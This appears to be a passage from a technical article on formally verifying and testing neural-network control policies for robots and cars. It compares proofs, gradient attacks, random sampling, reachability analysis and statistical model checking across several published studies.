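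The attack was also weak. It started once, from the centre of each box, and took 40 steps of 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The input for the target's direction ranges from 0 to 1, and the attack could not reach values below 0.1 or above 0.9. Forty steps through a network of this size take a small fraction of a second, so the attack could have restarted from many other states in the seconds that Marabou usually took.

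Both methods used the same boxes and the same definition of a violation, but had very different time budgets. One short attack missed a third of the violations, and the experiment did not measure how many a longer attack would miss. Amir and colleagues did not try random sampling.

They did not attack the loops either, because they consider gradient methods inadequate for properties that span several steps. But their set-up makes loops easy to simulate. The distance sensors are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so a turn shifts the readings by one place and adds one new reading. To test for the right-left loop, a tester chooses eight distances and a target position and runs the policy twice. A full circle takes twelve distances and twelve runs. Random sampling or Bayesian optimisation could search over these inputs. A gradient attack could too, because the shift from one step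 to the next is linear.

In 214 of the 2,340 collision queries, Marabou proved that no violation exists, which incomplete methods could not have done. However, a violation counted only if the score for moving forward beat both other scores by a set margin. The margin was different for each learning algorithm. To set it, Amir and colleagues sampled about 4,000 decisions and chose a value larger than the gap between the top two action scores in 75% of them.

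A policy could therefore pass while choosing to drive into an obstacle, as long as it preferred this by no more than it prefers the best action in three quarters of its ordinary decisions. For PPO the margin was 4.821, and under softmax an action with that lead over both turns has a probability of 98%. The margin makes the reported violations more convincing, and the true number of policies with a collision violation is at least 752. Showing that a policy never drives into an obstacle would require a margin of zero.

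### A proved bound, an attack and 1,000 random draws

When actions are continuous, the methods can differ in how large an action they report. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, compared three such figures for how much a robot arm's commands can change if the camera shifts slightly. The arm's task was to put a bowl in a drawer. Its policy learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the methods work the same way for both.

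A fixed vision network condenses the camera images into 32 numbers. The policy computes the next ten commands from these numbers, the arm's position and a code for the task. The state set is a box in which each of the 32 numbers can change by up to 0.24. Huang and colleagues chose this value by moving the camera by up to one degree and one millimetre and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting changes.

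The proved bound comes from enclosing the possible commands in a zonotope, a set described by a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with each weight between −1 and 1. Because the outputs share these directions, a zonotope keeps some of the dependence between outputs that plain intervals lose. Each ReLU that can switch between active and inactive adds a direction to cover the error of approximating it.

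They also trained some policies to have a narrow enclosure, which they call set-based training. The table compares these with policies trained only to imitate, with three training runs of each kind. The figures summarise 15 test observations per policy and leave out the gripper:

| Training | Half-width of the proved enclosure | Largest change found by the attack | Largest change in 1,000 random draws |
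|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based, run 1 | 3.314 | 0.188 | 0.088 |
| Set-based, run 2 | 1.740 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Set-based, run 3 | 2.498 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
| Imitation only, run 1 | 691.088 | 0.760 | 0.302 |
| Imitation only, run 2 | 321.210 | 0.623 | 0.225 |
| Imitation only, run 3 | 649.899 | 0.619 | 0.292 |

With set-based training, the enclosure was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change the attack found. The ratio was above 500 for the policies trained only to imitate and for two other groups that served as controls. Because set-based training aims to make policies easy to enclose, the ratio for an ordinary policy would probably be much higher than 16.

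The true largest change lies between the attack's figure and the proved limit. The attack ran the policy on actual points in the box, so a change of 0.188 can occur in the first run. The enclosure contains every command the policy can give for the box, including the normal command, so the largest possible change is at most the enclosure's full width, which is 6.628 in the first run. The half-width in the table may be too small to serve as this limit, because it is measured from the enclosure's centre, while the attack measured change from the normal command, which may lie off-centre.

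The true value's position within this range is unknown. Set-based training cut the enclosure's width by a factor of about 185 to 260, but it reduced the attack's figure by a factor of only 4 to 6. This suggests that most of the original width came from the approximation and covered commands the policy could never have produced. This evidence is indirect, and an engineer who needs a guaranteed limit of 1 can't use it.

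The random draws reached less than half of what the attack found, but even a policy without a hidden spike could produce a gap this large. If a command were simply the sum of the 32 changes, it would be largest when all 32 were at their limits in the same direction, which practically never happens in a random draw. The largest sum from 1,000 uniform draws would be roughly a third of the maximum. For the set-based policies, the random draws reached 38% to 47% of the attack's figure.

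All three methods worked on the same box, but again the budgets differed. The attack took 5,000 gradient steps (100 from each of 50 starting points), while random sampling used 1,000 draws. In the example of the sum, going from 1,000 to 5,000 draws would raise the largest value by only about 12%, so the unequal budget probably explains little of the gap. Unlike the attack, random sampling also lets the tester say with 95% confidence, for each observation, that at most 0.3% of the box leads to a larger change than the largest one drawn.

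The box only approximates the effect of camera shifts. Huang and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to actual camera shifts in the simulator, using 200 starting situations with one random shift for each. A new score has a 99% probability of staying within the second-largest of the 200 scores. In the second set-based run, this bound was 0.113, more than the 0.104 that the attack found in the box. The bound can exceed the attack's result because each score was the worst of 16 states and because some camera shifts move the 32 numbers out of the box, as happened in 24 of 100 further test situations. Even a tight bound proved for the box does not apply to those shifts.

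### Violation rates and collision counts

In *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a robot navigates more safely if its training rooms get harder step by step. They compared three training methods in ordinary test runs, then used a verifier to support the results. A simulated warehouse robot with 51 laser readings had to reach a target without a map. End-to-end training put the robot in a difficult room from the start, while the other two methods trained it in two easier rooms first. Transfer learning froze part of the network after each easier room, and fine-tuning kept the whole network trainable. All three methods used the same number of training steps.

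The researchers then counted collisions in the training room and in five new ones. Separately, they used the verifier ProVe, which splits the state set into ever smaller boxes, to measure violation rates for five rules such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right".

| Training method | Mean violation rate | Collision rate compared with end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 6.86% | About 10 points lower |
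| Fine-tuning | 9.42% | About 1 point higher |
| End-to-end | 10.44% | |

In the study by Marzari and colleagues, the formal analysis and the tests both ranked transfer learning best, but they ranked the other two methods in opposite order. Fine-tuning had a lower violation rate than end-to-end training but slightly more collisions. On one of the five rules, transfer learning had the highest violation rate of the three, although the differences there were about as large as the variation between policies. Marzari and colleagues conclude that the formal analysis confirms the test results, but two unrelated measures would agree on the best of three methods one time in three, so this is weak evidence that violation rates predict collisions.

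The two measures also cover different states. The rule quoted above applies when ten particular laser readings are all below a quarter of their range. This is true of about one in a million states drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, but a robot driving along a wall may be in this situation for minutes. ProVe, however, gives equal weight to every combination of the remaining readings, including many that no room would produce.

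Rule violations and collisions are also different events. A robot can break one of the five rules by turning towards a nearby obstacle, then correct itself before it hits anything. It can also crash without breaking any of them. A violation rate of 6.86% therefore can't be converted into a probability of collision.

Testing whether the verifier was needed would require drawing random states from the same five boxes. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of a rate near 7% is about 0.25 percentage points, small enough to separate transfer learning from the other two methods. Marzari and colleagues did not try this and give no running time for ProVe.

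### How to run the missing comparison

The navigation policies that Amir and colleagues trained would suit a direct comparison of Sherlock, random sampling and Bayesian optimisation. The policies and code are public, and Marabou can settle each collision query in seconds. Running those queries again with a margin of zero would give the correct answers before the comparison.

All three methods could analyse the same number. Let d₁ be the score for moving forward minus the score for turning left, and d₂ the score for moving forward minus the score for turning right. The policy moves forward if both are positive, that is, if the smaller one is positive. The smaller one equals d₁ − ReLU(d₁ − d₂), so a small addition to the network can compute it. Sherlock can then bound the maximum of this output, Bayesian optimisation can search for a high value, and random sampling can record the highest value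 found.

The time reported for each method should include all its steps, such as fitting the Gaussian process or setting up the MILP. A single time limit would favour whichever method finishes just before it, so it would be better to report results after a second, a minute and an hour. Randomised methods need several runs with different random seeds. Since Sherlock uses the weights, the comparison should also include a gradient attack with many restarts. Otherwise, a win for Sherlock might only reflect its access to the weights.

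Anyone who tunes a method, for instance by choosing the length scale of the Gaussian process, should use policies outside the test set. The 780 policies form 156 families of five, and the policies in each family share a random seed but differ in their amount of training. Policies from one family probably share many flaws, so each family should be kept whole in either the tuning set or the test set.

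The comparison also needs queries where the property holds, which only Sherlock can prove. For the other queries, the experimenters should report what share of the box violates the property. If that share is above 0.1%, about 3,000 random draws will find a violation 95% of the time, in well under a second, so a more sophisticated method can improve little on random sampling. The methods will differ more when the violating region is smaller, but it is unclear how many of the 2,126 known violations lie in such small regions.

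The ranking would apply to networks with 32 ReLUs. It could easily be different for a policy with thousands of ReLUs, where Sherlock may take hours to complete a proof while a random draw still takes a fraction of a millisecond.

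## Which states the policy will actually meet

A proof or test over a set of states shows what the policy would do in those states, but not whether the system ever enters them. That depends on where the system starts, outside disturbances, and how the controlled system (the plant) responds to each action.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose the example policy controls a plant whose next state is 0.5x + u(x) + w, where w is a disturbance. While x is at most 0.700, the command is 0.2x, so the next state is 0.7x + w. Without disturbances, a system that starts at 0.5 or below moves towards zero and never comes near the spike. A verifier that checks the whole interval [0, 1] returns x = 0.701 as a counterexample. The counterexample is correct, but an engineer could spend weeks retraining the policy to remove a violation that can't happen under these conditions.

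If w can take any value from 0 to 0.25, three consecutive disturbances of 0.25 raise x from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.67, then 0.719. If the third is 0.232 instead, x reaches 0.701 and the policy commands 1.1402. A tester who collects on-policy states in a simulator without disturbances will never see this command, because x never rises above its starting value in those runs.

### Pushing a set of states forward

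Reachability analysis avoids both errors by enclosing all the states that the system can enter:

1. Take the set of possible starting states.
2. Enclose the actions that the policy can choose in that set.
3. Push the states and actions through a model of the plant, allowing every permitted disturbance, and enclose the resulting states.
4. Return to step 2 with the new set.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. If one does, the result is inconclusive, as with any over-approximation.

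The enclosure can grow even while the true set shrinks. Take a plant whose next state is x + u and a policy that always chooses u = −0.5x, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. Each step halves x. With intervals for both states and actions, two steps from [1, 2] look like this:

| Step | Enclosed actions | Enclosed states | True states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [−1, −0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
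| 2 | [−0.75, 0] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |

The action ranges are exact for the sets they cover. The error comes from the addition, which combines x = 2 with the action −0.5, although the policy chooses that action only at x = 1. Each step makes the enclosure 1.5 times as wide, while the true set of reachable states halves in width, so the enclosure is nine times too wide after two steps and about 59,000 times too wide after ten.

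With several state variables, boxes cause a further loss of precision called the wrapping effect. If the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 41% longer. Eight rounds of rotating and re-boxing make the box 16 times as wide, although the true set never grows. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) names this effect and the use of boxes as major reasons early closed-loop tools gave such loose results.

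The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states to find the states that lead to them. For the plant 0.5x + u(x) with no disturbance, any x in [0, 1] outside the spike leads to 0.7x, which is at most 0.7. The command exceeds 1 only above 0.70086, so the system can reach a violating state only from inside the spike. One backward step therefore rules out nearly every starting state as a route to a violation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports that this improves performance, but it describes forward analysis of nonlinear systems as already quite challenging.

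### Sherlock on an unwound control loop

Dutta and colleagues avoided the loss between steps by giving Sherlock an unwound control loop, like those in their benchmarks. The loop chains the controller with a network that imitates the plant. Because Sherlock's MILP keeps each action tied to the state that caused it, two steps of the halving example would give [0.25, 0.5], widened by at most the tolerance δ at each end. The drawback is that every step adds more ReLUs.

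An example from Dutta and colleagues has three state variables and follows the equations ẋ = −x³ + y, ẏ = y³ + z and ż = u, where a dot means the rate of change. The plant network has one hidden layer of 300 neurons. The controller learned from model predictive control on states between −0.5 and 0.5. Dutta and colleagues computed the reachable sets from a starting box with sides of 0.05 until the sets lay entirely within 0.05 of zero in every variable.

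The proof covers 1/8,000 of the volume on which the controller was trained. It also applies only to the plant network, and Dutta and colleagues give no bound on how far that network departs from the equations. If the network is slightly wrong at each step, the real system could miss the target box even though the proof is correct. The proof doesn't cover the states between time steps.

### Sherlock with Flow*

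Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Demo Abstract : Sherlock*, removed the plant network by combining Sherlock with Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations. They report that simply passing intervals back and forth between the two tools failed on every one of their benchmarks. They therefore replaced the policy's action range with a formula. For each control step, the method works as follows:

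1. Flow* supplies an enclosure of the current states.
2. Sherlock finds a polynomial in the state and an error interval such that, for every enclosed state, the policy's action equals the polynomial plus some value in the interval.
3. Flow* substitutes this expression for the action and encloses the plant's motion until the next decision.

In the halving example, suppose the formula is −0.5x with an error of at most 0.01. The next state is then 0.5x plus or minus 0.01, so the enclosure is [0.49, 1.01] after one step and [0.235, 0.515] after two. The second enclosure is 12% too wide, compared with 800% for intervals.

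In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) fit the polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs, then compute a rigorous bound on its distance from the network. Bad samples can loosen the enclosure but can't make it wrong. If every sample of the example policy missed the spike, the fit would be 0.2x, and a correct error interval would have to stretch from 0 to 1 to include the tip.

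The 11 benchmarks had 2 to 17 state variables, and the largest was a model of a quadrotor. One of the networks had around 500 neurons. The controllers learned from model predictive control, not reinforcement learning. The method verified all 11 for their chosen starting states. When an enclosure overlapped the unsafe states, Dutta and colleagues used gradients and random restarts to search for an actual run that failed, and added any they found to the training data.

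The guarantee covers all times up to a fixed horizon, including times between decisions. It holds if the differential equations are correct, disturbances stay within a stated set, and the system starts in the chosen box.

How well current methods scale depends heavily on the plant. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which uses linear bounds like those of CROWN, includes an application with 270 state variables. But few methods scale when the plant is nonlinear, according to Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues in *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (2026).

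### Proofs without a time limit

A guarantee over a fixed horizon is of limited use for a controller that runs all day. An invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave, provides one with no time limit. If disturbances in the first example never exceed 0.2, the interval [0, 0.69] is an invariant, because the largest next state is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 = 0.683. This one-step calculation proves that a system starting at 0.5 or below never reaches the spike.

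When no simple invariant is known, k-induction may work. The verifier looks for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, reachable or not, that end in a violation. If there are none, and the first few steps from the real starting states are safe, no run can end in a violation. If the verifier finds such a sequence, it may begin in a state that the system never enters, so the result is inconclusive and the verifier tries a larger k.

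*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies this method to Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora has 48 ReLUs and receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. The verifier proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. The proof took a few seconds and used k = 2, which means that Aurora raises the rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions under those conditions. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

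### A car that rarely saw another car brake

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived the property for a policy from a proof about the plant. The policy drives a car behind another in a single lane and chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the cars never collide, on a trip of any length, if every action satisfies a certain condition.

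The condition is that the policy's car must be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as it can and the policy can't react until its next decision. Suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², decisions are one second apart, and each car is 5 metres long. The policy's car travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. They need 90 and 40 metres to stop, so their positions must be more than 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres apart for braking to be enough. If the policy keeps the same speed for another second, its car travels 30 metres before braking, which is safe only if the cars start more than 85 metres apart. At 70 metres, the policy must therefore brake.

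A network verifier can then check whether the policy chooses a permitted action in every state from which a collision is still avoidable. Stopping distances depend on the square of the speed, and most network verifiers can't handle squared terms. Prebet and colleagues therefore used NCubeV, which accepts polynomial properties and can list all the regions where the policy violates them.

Prebet and colleagues first had to change the policy's actions. In the policies supplied with the case study, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. They trained a new network whose brake action slows the car.

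NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 violating regions. Prebet and colleagues started simulator runs from a state in each region. When the car ahead followed the simulator's standard traffic model, they found 538 crashes, all of which braking would have avoided. When it made an emergency stop instead, there were 3,593 crashes.

Prebet and colleagues also sampled 1,000 starting states from which a collision was avoidable. With the car ahead braking hard and the policy's car limited to its weakest guaranteed braking, the policy crashed in 996 runs, although it had performed flawlessly in its training environment. They explain that cars in the standard traffic model rarely brake hard, so the policy never learned to allow for it. The training environment also always gave the policy full braking power, and they suspect that its starting states covered only a small part of the possible range.

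They then trained a smaller network in an environment where other cars often made emergency stops and 80% of runs began in states from which a collision was avoidable:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Violating regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, standard traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, car ahead braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, car ahead braking | 996 | 0 |

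The first three rows don't show which network is better, because the first check covered two cars and the second covered up to five. The number of regions also doesn't show their size or how often the car would enter them. The last two rows for the second network are compatible because NCubeV searched the whole set, including combinations of speed and distance that the sampler would rarely or never draw. A thousand runs without a crash limit the crash rate to 0.3% only for starting states drawn in the same way.

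Comparing the proof with the tests also exposed an error in the simulator. In 181 of the second network's crashes in standard traffic, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The simulator moved the cars in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, braking prevented the crash in these cases, but in almost all of them the car still crashed when it followed the network.

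A violation of the property therefore means that the policy took an action that leaves no way to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes hard. Whether a crash follows depends on what that car does. A safety monitor can also check the same condition while the car is driving. When Prebet and colleagues let a monitor replace every forbidden action of the first network, crashes fell from 996 to zero.

### Sampling whole runs

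Statistical model checking samples complete runs, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. The formulas for single states then apply to the share of runs that fail, so if 2,995 sampled runs include no failures, that share is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

| | Reachability proof | Statistical model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | All states in a set | Drawn from a distribution |
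| Disturbances | All within stated limits | Drawn from a distribution |
| Best result | No run fails within the horizon | At most a share p of runs fail, with stated confidence |
| What it requires | Equations or bounds for the plant | A simulator or the real system |

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how long each run lasts, but the failure rate they establish applies only to runs of that length. If each run lasts ten minutes, a failure rate of 0.1% per run allows about six failures in 1,000 hours of operation. Ten-minute runs also can't detect a failure that takes eleven minutes to develop.

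Reachability analysis and statistical model checking can give opposite impressions of the same system. Suppose the disturbances in the first example are independent, occur on 1% of steps, and are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.25. Reachability analysis correctly shows that a system starting at 0.5 can exceed the command limit after three steps. The probability of this is about one in 120 billion, so statistical model checking would find no failures and would correctly indicate that they are extremely rare.

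That figure assumes the disturbances are independent. If 1% of runs occur in a storm that disturbs every step, disturbances are just as common overall, but the failure is 10,000 times as likely. A reachability proof assumes only that no disturbance exceeds 0.25, so it holds for any pattern of disturbances within that limit. Engineers often know the size of the largest disturbance better than they know how disturbances cluster, and in that case the proof's assumption is better supported than the assumption of independence.

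Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that falls between formal verification and sampling-based testing. It simulates runs from many closely spaced starting states and covers the states in between by using a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the starting state changes. It works with a wider range of models than set-based reachability does, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of state variables, as with the grids of single states described earlier.

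### When the model is wrong

Both methods can give a correct answer about a model that doesn't match the real plant. The invariant above assumed that the next state is 0.5x + u(x) + w, with disturbances of at most 0.2. If the coefficient of x is actually 0.55, which is 10% higher, four disturbances of 0.2 carry x from 0.5 to 0.705, past the start of the spike. The proof that the invariant holds at every future step then doesn't apply to the real plant.

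A reachability analysis can allow for such errors by using a range for the factor, say from 0.45 to 0.55. A proof then covers every plant in the range, but the enclosures are wider, so the analysis is more likely to end without a result. In this example it could not produce a proof, because one of the plants does reach the spike.

A tester can avoid using a model by sampling runs from the real system, but real runs are slow and a crash has real consequences. Most testers therefore use a simulator, which is also a model and can be wrong in ways that are hard to see, as in the highway study. Comparing a few hundred real runs with the simulator's predictions would at least reveal large errors.

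Manganaris and colleagues criticise set-based reachability tools for requiring highly accurate, deterministic models in particular formats, and note that most successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. In the other 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for claims that cover several steps, so the tools are hard to compare. They also list as an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy and plant together, or to a whole set of possible environments.

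### Policies with memory and camera images

A policy with memory also bases its action on earlier observations. Aurora's memory is simple because its last ten sets of measurements are ordinary inputs. But a box around those inputs contains many histories that can't occur. From one decision to the next, nine of the ten sets carry over, shifted by one place, and Amir and colleagues added this as a constraint to rule out impossible sequences.

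A recurrent network instead stores its memory in a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as an unsafe action chosen with a hidden state that some real history could produce. Verifiers usually enclose the hidden states in a larger set and cannot determine which members of that set are possible, so they may return a counterexample that no history leads to. Sampling whole runs avoids this problem because the policy builds up its hidden state along the way, but sampling hidden states at random can still produce impossible ones.

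Transformers, which process a history of varying length at once, are even harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and softmax are not piecewise linear, so they can't be split into on and off cases as ReLUs can. Manganaris and colleagues mention first attempts to analyse transformers and diffusion models, which many current robot policies use, but see scale as a bottleneck.

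When a policy acts on camera images, a closed-loop proof needs a model of the camera as well as the plant, because the policy's next input is what the camera would see from the next state. A 100-by-100 greyscale image has 10,000 pixel values, but six numbers fix the camera's position and direction. If the scene doesn't change, almost all the images allowed by setting a range for each pixel are therefore ones the camera could never take. Manganaris and colleagues cite an early proof for a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, but the proof required linear dynamics and a ReLU network.

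They consider falsification more practical for realistic systems because it needs far fewer assumptions about the network and the model. One method they describe is for self-driving systems that combine a learned vision component with a conventional controller. It first uses a simplified description of the vision component to look for vision errors that would make the controller fail. It then checks whether the real vision network makes such errors, and uses the result to refine the description.
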